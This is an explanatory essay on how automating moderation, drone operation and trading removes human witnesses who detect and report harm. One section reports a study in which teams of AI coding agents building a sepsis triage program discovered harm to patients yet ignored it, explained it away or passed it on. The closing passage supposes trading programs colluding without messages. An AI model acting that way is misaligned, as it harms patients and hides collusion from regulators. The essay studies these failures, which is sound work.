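Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since begun to replace reviewers on purpose. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and more on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times investigation, reports that large language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. For some types of content, Meta wants them to handle nine out of ten requests by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said the aim was to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies this and says the reason is quality.

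Its main evidence is a set of internal tests in which the models made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10 percent more violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds results for particular problems. A system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Meta also says it tests each model against its most experienced reviewers before using it, monitors it afterward, and has people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

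Comparisons like these are better evidence than a count of complaints, because someone checks the decisions whether or not a user objects. But a 13 percent reduction means little without the original error rate, and total mistakes can still rise. If the models make 13 percent fewer mistakes per decision but make twice as many decisions, total mistakes rise by 74 percent, since 2 × 0.87 = 1.74. The average error rate can also fall because a model does better in English, even if it does worse in a language with fewer speakers.

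Some of Meta's other figures are harder to interpret. The company says AI cut user reports of impersonation of prominent people by 80 percent. Reports would fall if the system removed most impostors, but also if it removed only the clumsy ones and left those that users don't recognize. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion is 200 million. Because the figure is a share of everything posted, it does not show what share of removals were wrong.

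Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the company was introducing its AI moderation models too quickly and lacked adequate metrics for judging their performance, which Meta disputes. One of them said the models still remove or shadow-ban harmless posts, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In November 2026 others told the Guardian that layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. According to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they also said that the systems handle nuance badly, especially outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta answered that it applies the same rules to everyone, that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people, and that users can appeal.

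Both accounts could be accurate. A few employees can't observe the average error rate across billions of posts, but they see the cases that go wrong and how long it takes to find someone who can fix them. Software can also repeat one mistake across many accounts within hours, whereas a thousand reviewers seldom make the same mistake on the same day. Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled its wrongful removals for a brief period in late 2025.

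An outside count gives the employees some support. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times the previous rate. But 657 is a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the accounts Meta disables, and the group may have recorded more takedowns because it became better known.

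The shift may also make errors harder to detect. Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, and it will have fewer new decisions to train them on as reviewers handle fewer cases. Meta is also beginning to use AI to measure prevalence, a measurement that is already sensitive to how reviewers label the samples. After Meta changed its reviewers' training and workflow, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.09–0.11 percent. If similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, violations they overlook will also be missing from the prevalence figure.

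The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has welcomed the possible benefits, including better coverage of neglected languages and less distressing work for reviewers. It has also called for independent oversight of the transition and for data that would let outsiders assess performance. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026), the board announced a study that will draw on early access to Meta's new system. Because that access is confidential, the public will have to rely on what the board chooses and is allowed to publish.

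### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU has gone furthest in making platforms count their own errors. The DSA lets users complain to the platform for free and, if that fails, take the dispute to an independent body. In the two years to February 2026, users appealed against 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, found that platforms reversed their decisions in 39 percent of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcome they disclosed. The rate was 46 percent at TikTok and just under 10 percent at YouTube.

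This covers only decisions that somebody contested, so the tally goes too far in calling it the closest thing to a self-graded error rate. The 2020 calculation can be repeated for TikTok. The company reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, and its transparency report lists 258.7 million removals and other actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, which gives a known error rate of about 2.8 percent. However, Trujillo and colleagues found only 169.2 million such actions by TikTok in the EU's public database, which should contain the same ones, and that number gives a rate of 4.2 percent. Both rates are rough because some complaints concern posts that TikTok left up.

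Other platforms' records are even less consistent. YouTube reported 30 million actions of this kind, not counting advertisements, but the database holds 170,000. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labeled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X labeled nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, although it supposedly made nearly all of them on the day the post appeared. Researchers could not use these labels to find out whether automated decisions are wrong more often than human ones.

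Very few users take a dispute outside the platform. The tally for the half-year is 14,989 such disputes, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of the cases they closed, though much of that figure may come from platforms failing to cooperate. When a platform does not supply the disputed content, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default. Default decisions made up two thirds of the rulings against platforms in its first *Transparency Report* (2025).

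The centre's second report covers April 2025 to March 2026 and separates the two kinds of ruling:

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, without seeing the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after review | 1,193 | 12% |

When reviewers saw the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. They overturned 52 percent of removals and 63 percent of decisions to leave a post up. The 63 percent figure shows that missed violations can also produce a signal, if someone sees the post, minds enough to report it, and persists after the platform declines to remove it.

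The signal was weakest for account suspensions, where users lose the most. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150 because it lacked enough material on the rest. It sided with the user in about a third of the cases it reviewed. Its rulings are not binding, and it still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry them out.

The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. In the meantime it had started to cover Instagram and account suspensions, and user groups had encouraged people to file, so the increase does not show that moderation got worse. Platforms can also lower the count by suspending users who repeatedly make plainly unfounded complaints. They imposed 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, more than 90 percent of them at YouTube. Many of those complaints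 were presumably unfounded, but suspended users also cannot report real errors.

The European Commission is trying to improve both platforms' moderation data and the ways users can report content and contest decisions. On December 2, 2026, it met the platforms to discuss inconsistencies in their reporting, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Two days earlier, it had made binding Meta's commitments to simplify reporting illegal content and contesting decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If the changes work, complaints about Meta should rise in 2027 even if its moderation gets no worse.

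## Workers who witness harm and can report it

A content moderator sees thousands of posts and knows the rules and targets behind moderation decisions, so she may recognize a problem that no single user could see from their own posts. Employees in many other jobs can also detect harm from the inside. It often hurts them too, which gives them a reason to refuse the work, sue, or talk to a journalist or regulator. Automating the job spares workers this harm, but it also removes them as witnesses.

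### What the work does to moderators

Content moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to judge a post, and any post may show a murder or the abuse of a child. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. On a standard questionnaire, 24.4 percent had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a third had scores that suggest clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly did hardly any better than the weekly or monthly group.

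The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot prove that the material caused their distress. Its high response rate still makes it more reliable than earlier anonymous online surveys. Those surveys found moderate to severe distress in 34.6 percent of respondents, but the most troubled people may have been more likely to respond. Half of the 89 people who had moved from customer support to moderation said their wellbeing had improved.

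### From injury to lawsuit

Selena Scola, a former Facebook moderator, sued the company in 2018 over unsafe working conditions. Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement in 2020. According to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Agrees to Pay $52 Million in Settlement With Moderators*, the settlement covered 11,250 moderators, who would each receive at least $1,000, and up to $50,000 if they had post-traumatic stress disorder. That averages about $4,600 a person before any legal costs. Facebook also promised more counseling and changes to the work. A California judge gave final approval in July 2021. Because the two sides settled, no trial made Facebook's internal evidence public.

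The Kenyan cases have gone further. Daniel Motaung moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, alleging among other things that they had fought his attempts to organize a union. A month later, the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press, according to Nothias, a researcher at New York University. Meta decided to close the Nairobi hub in January 2023, and 183 moderators sued that March. They alleged that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the cases because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators directly. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023, and the Court of Appeal ruled against Meta in September 2024.

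In April 2026, a judge ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to face cross-examination (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The moderators dispute the director's sworn statement, including the claims that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Their lawyer said the order cleared the way for full hearings. In November, The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, was still calling for compensation and official investigations (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

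The medical evidence is alarming but hard to generalize from. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the 185 claimants and classed 81 percent as having severe PTSD. The 144 had volunteered, and a diagnosis would help their case. Even if none of the other 41 had severe PTSD, though, the rate among all claimants would be about 63 percent. Meta declined to comment on the reports, but said it requires contractors to provide counseling and that moderators can blur graphic images.

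### What moderators revealed about the platforms

The court papers also describe how quickly Facebook's moderators had to work. Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, reports that moderators at Sama first had 70 seconds, and later only 50, to find any violation, make a decision and label the post. Users whose posts were removed could not have known this. If the moderators are right, some errors came from haste, and clearer rules would not have prevented them.

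Moderators may also know things about a video that its label does not record. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes a moderator who recognized his friends in footage within weeks of starting the job. A classifier could have labeled the footage correctly without identifying them.

Other insiders have supplied evidence about harm to users. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents, told the US Congress that the company was "fueling ethnic violence" in Ethiopia. She said the documents showed that it had done little to stop the violence. In a third Kenyan lawsuit, filed later, the claimants accuse Facebook of amplifying hatred during Ethiopia's civil war and doing too little to moderate it.

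TikTok's moderators have spoken publicly about the AI replacing them. The company laid off dozens of moderators in February 2025 as it shifted work to software, according to OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation*. That July, moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace their team with AI and contractors. They said they had trained the software taking their jobs and that it would miss harmful posts. They had an interest in saying so, but they had also seen the software's mistakes firsthand. In July 2026, TikTok announced another 300 job cuts in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

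A layoff after a complaint does not prove retaliation, because employers have other reasons to dismiss moderators. In Barcelona, the outsourcing company Telus laid off 2,062 people who had moderated content for Meta, citing the end of its contract. More than half had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination, and a minority union calls the layoffs retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The main unions had agreed to the layoff terms. Whatever the reason for a layoff, former employees can describe only what happened before they left.

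### Drone crews

Drones removed aircrew deaths as a harm signal but created a new kind of witness. The pilot of a crewed aircraft usually leaves soon after an attack, while a drone crew may watch a place for days before a strike and then see the result. "They witness the carnage," said Jean Lin Otto, an epidemiologist who studied both groups for the US military (quoted in Kelly, *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*).

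Otto's study of diagnoses from 2003 to 2011 found similar rates of mental health problems in drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, though she had expected drone pilots to have more. Both groups had lower rates than people in other Air Force jobs. Kieffer and Stahlman extended the comparison to mid-2019 and again found that both groups had a lower risk than the rest of the Air Force.

Research on trauma is consistent with this. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 8.2 percent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months, compared with a typical 10 to 18 percent of deployed combat troops. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports on tests of 41 Israeli operators, most of whom had seen battlefield scenes. Their average depression and anxiety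 scores were well below the levels that indicate a disorder.

These figures may understate the distress. Pilots who admit symptoms risk losing permission to fly, and someone who kills from a safe distance may not meet the formal definition of PTSD, which requires exposure to particular kinds of trauma. Xue and colleagues describe guilt and moral conflict among operators who carry out strikes, but their claim that operators sometimes have more PTSD than combat troops does not fit the figures they cite. Drone pilots do not seem to be ill more often than other pilots, although the work has deeply disturbed some crew members.

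A few people who worked on the US drone program have told the public what they saw. In 2015, four former members, including the sensor operator Brandon Bryant, wrote to President Obama that the strikes were fueling terrorism. One of them, Michael Haas, told the Guardian that crews had called children "fun-size terrorists". The same year, The Intercept published leaked documents showing that, during five months of an American operation in Afghanistan, nearly nine out of ten people killed in air strikes were not the intended targets. A judge later sentenced Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for leaking documents about the drone program.

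Software that watches the video and selects the targets does not get bored, as a crew member might, and it may leave the military with a more complete record than any crew member's memory. But the military controls that record. After he left the Air Force, Bryant could describe what he had seen. Investigators who want the video must first suspect that something went wrong and then persuade the military to release it.

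### Who uncovers fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees revealed 17 percent of the frauds that outsiders or staff exposed, more than auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 percent), whose job is to catch fraud.

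A 2024 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners covered 1,921 cases of fraud against organizations around the world. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, and employees supplied 52 percent of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly 22 percent of the frauds. The study doesn't measure how many frauds employees saw and kept quiet about, because it covers only cases that somebody discovered.

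Dyck and his coauthors found that 82 percent of the employee whistleblowers they could identify said that, as a result of speaking up, they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Money can offset some of this harm. In health care, where US law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

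### The detection sum

Even if each employee is very unlikely to report a harm, a large workforce may be almost certain to produce one report. If n people witness the harm and each reports it with probability p, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.5 percent. With 1,000 witnesses, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or 0.7 percent, so the chance of a report is 99.3 percent. With 50 witnesses it is only 22 percent. A lone whistleblower is also easier to dismiss, and the chance that a second person will back her up falls even more steeply:

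| Witnesses | At least one report | At least two reports | At least one report, with a shared threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 96.0% | 50.0% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 26.4% | 43.3% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 2.6% | 19.7% |

The percentages in the first two columns hold only if witnesses decide independently. A confidentiality agreement links their decisions because everyone who signs it faces the same threat. Odongo reports that Sama's agreements remained in force after moderators left, and that the company told staff not to answer journalists' questions. Some moderators felt unable to tell even a therapist what was causing their symptoms.

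In the last column, a threat has an even chance of silencing the entire workforce. If it doesn't, each witness has a 1 percent chance of reporting, so the average is still 0.5 percent. The threat hardly changes the chance of a report when there are 50 witnesses, but it halves the chance when there are 1,000, and hiring more people cannot raise it above 50 percent.

Habituation can also affect coworkers together. Spence and DeMarco cite earlier research in which moderators described becoming cynical, desensitized and detached. If months of similar work reduce each person's chance of reporting to 0.05 percent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 witnesses reports is only 39 percent. Coworkers can also encourage one another, as may have happened when 183 moderators went to court ten months after Motaung did.

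### Is the information worth the trauma?

At a reporting rate of 0.5 percent, about 995 of every 1,000 witnesses bear the distress without reporting it. AI that reviews the worst videos, by contrast, definitely spares people from seeing them. RMIT calls the prospect of fewer traumatized workers a good thing, and it is. The chance that a worker will eventually sue does not justify making people watch videos of murders.

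People can notice that something is wrong without being traumatized. The employees who criticized Meta's 2026 shift to AI moderation were objecting to bad decisions rather than to an injury. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, the extra distress was concentrated among moderators with daily exposure. If that pattern is causal, a company could keep some human staff to spot harm and limit how often each person sees the worst material, with much less harm to their health.

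### When AI agents are the witnesses

AI agents that replace workers could report problems in their place. Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else, is one reason to doubt that they will. Suppose each witness's chance of reporting is inversely proportional to group size, falling from 0.5 percent among 50 people to 0.025 percent among 1,000. The chance of at least one report is then 22 percent in both groups.

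*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in software. The study compared single AI agents with teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

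In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight coding agents, which could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

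To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. When they found harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. This was partly because they were following instructions, which gave each agent a narrow task and didn't ask it to check the whole program.

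The next table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that gain could come from more testing, discovery and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
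| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them look harder for problems. Using both worked most reliably, although it only partly closed the gap for one model on the news task. In a separate test with consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised one model's teams above the single agent.

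Two other arrangements come closer to the reporting duties that companies give their human staff. In one, coding agents had to tell the manager about any safety concern. In the other, every agent was personally responsible for safety. Neither reliably closed the gap on the sepsis task. A duty to report problems does little if nobody looks for them, and a responsibility that everyone shares may be easy to neglect.

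Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis results better than the news results, where the three behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. But the model that labeled the sepsis transcripts already knew how each program had performed, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

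The experiments measured whether agents fixed problems inside a project, and gave the agents no way to alert a regulator or a journalist. When the manager is responsible for the harm, an agent that reports only to that manager cannot replace an employee who would go public. Eight copies of one model are also not eight independent witnesses, because the others will probably miss any harm that one copy has learned to overlook.

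## Automated trading and the warnings markets lost

Traders can warn one another without deciding to, unlike an employee, who has to choose whether to report a problem. The prices traders offer, and how urgently they offer them, show others what they want. In August 1987 the economist Sanford Grossman described how a popular computer rule could remove such a warning. Two months later the American stock market had the largest one-day fall in its history, and many people blamed the rule.

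### What the price of protection tells a market

A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price on a later date, even if the market price has fallen far below it. Investors buy puts as protection against a crash. Portfolio insurance offers similar protection without an option. It uses a computer program to sell some of the investor's stocks when prices fall and buy more when they rise, so the investor holds few stocks by the time prices are very low.

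Grossman (1987), in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, gave the example of a stock that costs $10 and rises or falls by 10 percent in each of two periods. It therefore ends at $12.10, $9.90 or $8.10. An investor has $1,000, earns no interest on cash and wants to finish with at least $900. The rule gives him these holdings:

| Stock price | Shares after trading | Cash | Total |
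|---|---|---|---|
| $10 at the start | 68.97 | $310 | $1,000 |
| $9 after a fall | 34.48 | $621 | $931 |
| $8.10 after a second fall | 34.48 | $621 | $900 |
| $11 after a rise | 97.18 | $0 | $1,069 |

He could end up with the same amount of money at every final price by using a put option instead of the rule. He would buy 97.18 shares for $971.80 and spend the other $28.20 on the right to sell them all for $900. He would pay that $28.20 before anything had gone wrong, so he would notice the cost. The rule costs him just as much, because he owns fewer shares when prices first rise, but nobody quotes him a figure. Under the rule he also has to sell half his shares at $9, and so does everyone else who follows it.

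Grossman's argument is that the price of the put would have warned the market about this selling:

1. The more investors plan to sell after a fall, the more prices will swing, and the more a put is worth.
2. If puts are too cheap, investors who want protection buy them instead of using the rule, which pushes the price up. If puts are too expensive, someone sells them and uses the rule to cover the risk, which pushes the price down.
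3. A high price therefore shows that many people want protection, and it discourages some of them from buying so much.
4. It also tells market timers, the investors who buy when prices are temporarily low, to keep money ready. Their buying limits the fall.

Whoever sold the put may still have to sell stocks to cover the risk, but the put makes that selling foreseeable without anyone having to announce a plan.

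Suppose either 50 or 500 investors like the one in the example follow the rule, and market timers cannot tell which. If the timers consider both numbers equally likely, they may set aside enough for the average, 275 investors.

| Investors using the rule | Shares they sell at $9 | Money needed to buy them | Money set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,724 | about $15,500 | about $85,300 |
| 500 | 17,240 | about $155,200 | about $85,300 |

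In the first case, most of the money goes unused. In the second, 45 percent of the shares have no buyer at $9, so the price has to fall further. The investors then get less for their shares than the rule assumed and may end up below their $900 floor.

Grossman did not claim that portfolio insurance had already made prices more volatile, and he wrote that the problem might never arise. If use of the rule grew slowly, market timers could learn about it from price movements. He also suggested that exchanges replace the missing signal by publishing the total of all orders waiting to be carried out at other prices. Brokers for one portfolio insurance firm had already tried announcing large sales in advance, a practice called sunshine trading. They had nothing to hide, because the sales followed a formula and did not reflect private knowledge about stocks, but exchange rules against prearranged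 trades limited what they could announce.

### October 19, 1987

On Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by Nicholas Brady, spent two months reconstructing what had happened. It estimated that institutions had between $60 billion and $90 billion of stocks under portfolio insurance, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. The width of that range supports Grossman, because even the Task Force, which had the trading records, could not give a more precise figure, and investors in October had known far less.

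Prices had already dropped about 10 percent between Wednesday and Friday. A typical rule required selling at least 20 percent of a portfolio after such a drop, or $12 billion across all insured portfolios on the lower estimate. Portfolio insurers, the firms that ran the rules, had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one of them told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks.

On Monday three insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock. Insurers also sold the equivalent of another $4 billion in stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market. These futures sales made up over 40 percent of futures trading, excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. The Task Force concluded that insurers had believed in an "illusion of liquidity". Liquidity is the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much, and each insurer had judged it from ordinary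 days, when the others were not selling. Pension funds had bought more stock during the year because they expected the insurance to get them out in time.

Some traders saw the selling coming. Aggressive institutions understood the insurers' rules and could tell that the insurers had fallen behind, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices. Grossman had expected informed market timers to steady the market, but they needed enough notice to set money aside. A trader who worked out on Friday what the insurers would do on Monday had little time to raise money but could sell without preparation.

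How much of the crash portfolio insurance caused is still in dispute. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with it, pointed out that insurers' sales on Monday came to only 0.2 percent of the value of the American stock market. By the usual rule of thumb, selling 1 percent of a company's shares lowers their price by about 1 percent, so the sales should hardly have mattered. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, reject the rule of thumb. They argue that trading in the whole market runs about 225 times faster than in a typical single stock. Selling 5 percent of a day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5 percent of a stock's daily volume every day for 225 days. For the crash as a whole they compare three figures:

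| | Fall in prices |
|---|---|
| What happened, over several days | 32% |
| Predicted by Kyle and Obizhaeva's model | 16.77% |
| Predicted by the rule of thumb | 0.63% |

On this account, the insurers' selling explains about half the fall. The estimate is rough because the model relies on orders for individual stocks from 2001 to 2005. The model predicts a 46 percent fall for the crash of 1929, but the actual fall was 25 percent. Kyle had also worked on the Task Force's staff.

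Shiller (1988) raises a different objection in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*. He surveyed investors just after the crash and found that 5.5 percent of institutions used portfolio insurance, while 10.2 percent had some policy of selling after losses. People had followed such policies long before computers, and portfolio insurers may only have made them more professional. Shiller suggested that this made the behavior more visible, since other traders could study a formula more easily than a hunch. He thought the public mood mattered at least as much. About half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the days before the crash.

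A few very large institutions did most of the selling, so the number of institutions is a poor guide to how much they sold. But Shiller is right that portfolio insurance cannot fully explain the crash. London was already down 10 percent by midday on Monday, although American funds had done some of the selling there.

*Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) later helped to explain how a small amount of selling could cause such a large fall in prices. In its model, investors treat a falling price as a sign that somebody has bad news. If they do not know that a formula is behind the sales, they lower their estimates of what stocks are worth and stop buying. According to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, an article critical of portfolio insurance, the model implies that insuring 5 percent of the market can set off a 30 percent fall if nobody else knows about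 it. This is a stronger form of Grossman's argument, because the missing information misleads buyers as well as leaving them short of money.

Investors who used portfolio insurance did not learn what it would cost until they needed it. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, wrote that the trading rules had assumed that trading would be cheap and prices would move without sudden gaps, and that the 1987 crash undermined both assumptions. Most programs still kept their clients above the promised minimum, but many did worse than expected.

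None of this proves that a larger market in puts would have prevented the crash. In *Program Trading and Market Volatility*, Grossman (1988) found no relation in ten months of daily data between volatility and the intensity of program trading, the computerized buying and selling of many stocks at once. That is evidence against the idea that computers make every day more turbulent, but much weaker evidence about portfolio insurance, since his theory concerned the rare day when many rules all call for selling.

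### The noise of the trading pit

Before trading moved to screens, futures traders stood in a crowded pit and made offers by shouting and using hand signals. In *Is Sound Just Noise?* (2001), Coval and Shumway tested whether the loudness of the shouting contained information that prices did not. They studied the Chicago Board of Trade's 30-year US Treasury bond futures pit, which held more than 400 people.

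Traders could do business entirely by hand signal, so shouting was optional. It was tiring, but it helped them get noticed, and in a busy pit a trader often dealt with the first person he noticed rather than the first to make the offer. People therefore shouted when they badly wanted to trade at once, perhaps because they expected trading to become harder. Since shouting took effort, the noise showed how urgently people wanted to trade, much as an autopilot's control effort reveals a fault that the flight path does not.

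Coval and Shumway pointed a microphone into the pit from a 20-foot tower and recorded the sound level every second on 46 days between May and September 1998. After subtracting the usual level for each time of day, they matched the sound to trades and prices over 17,590 minutes. They then tested whether the sound level predicted what happened next, after allowing for recent price changes, trading volume, movements in a stock index future and the time of day.

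When the sound level in the pit rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary amount, the chance that the price would move by two or more ticks (the smallest price steps) a minute later increased from 3.70 to 4.33 percent. The market also became less able to absorb orders. A typical surge of customers' orders moved the price by 0.11 ticks at the normal sound level and by 0.15 ticks when the pit had just been louder. The results held when the researchers left out the minutes around 148 scheduled news announcements, so the traders were not merely reacting to those announcements.

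These effects are small and come from a single pit. They show that the noise carried information, but not that traders did better by listening to it. Still, the traders seem to have valued the noise. The pit for 10-year notes had been next to the bond pit, but when the exchange moved to a new building in 1997, the two were 25 feet apart. Traders in the 10-year pit complained that they had lost their feel for the bond market. The exchange gave them live video of the bond pit, but nobody used the screens.

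An electronic exchange has no shouting, and traders would gain nothing by shouting or looking desperate, because its computer fills orders at the same price in the order they arrive. Screens show other information, such as lists of orders waiting at different prices, but traders can cancel those orders or keep their real intentions off the list.

### Two failures with nobody in the pit

On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. A joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the crash to a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's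 trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In one stretch of 14 seconds, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's computer then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The company's sale took about 20 minutes, whereas it had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that watched the price.

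The exchange's operator objected that the order was too small to have caused the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva's analysis partly supports this. They estimate that the sales were 1.49 percent of an average day's volume, and their model predicts a fall of 0.61 percent, while the actual fall was 5.12 percent. They suggest that the unusual speed of the selling magnified its effect. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that day that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

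At Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, computers did produce a warning. According to the SEC's 2013 order, the firm installed new software for handling customers' orders on only seven of its eight servers. On August 1, 2012, the eighth server began running a function the firm no longer used. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the function and an error. The firm had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

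In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system tried to fill 212 customer orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made things worse. The firm lost more than $460 million and soon had to sell itself to a competitor.

The two failures require different remedies. Knight needed somebody to read its messages, or a system that stopped trading when an error appeared. Closer attention to trading volume would not have helped the fund company's program, because volume was the misleading signal. The program needed information about how many buyers were willing to keep what they bought.

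### Collusion without messages

Illegal cooperation between traders usually leaves evidence, because the traders have to agree on what to do. American law against price-fixing generally requires proof of an agreement. When several large banks pleaded guilty in 2015 to rigging currency prices, the evidence included messages from a chat room that its members called "The Cartel". Trading programs that learned to cooperate on their own would leave no such messages.

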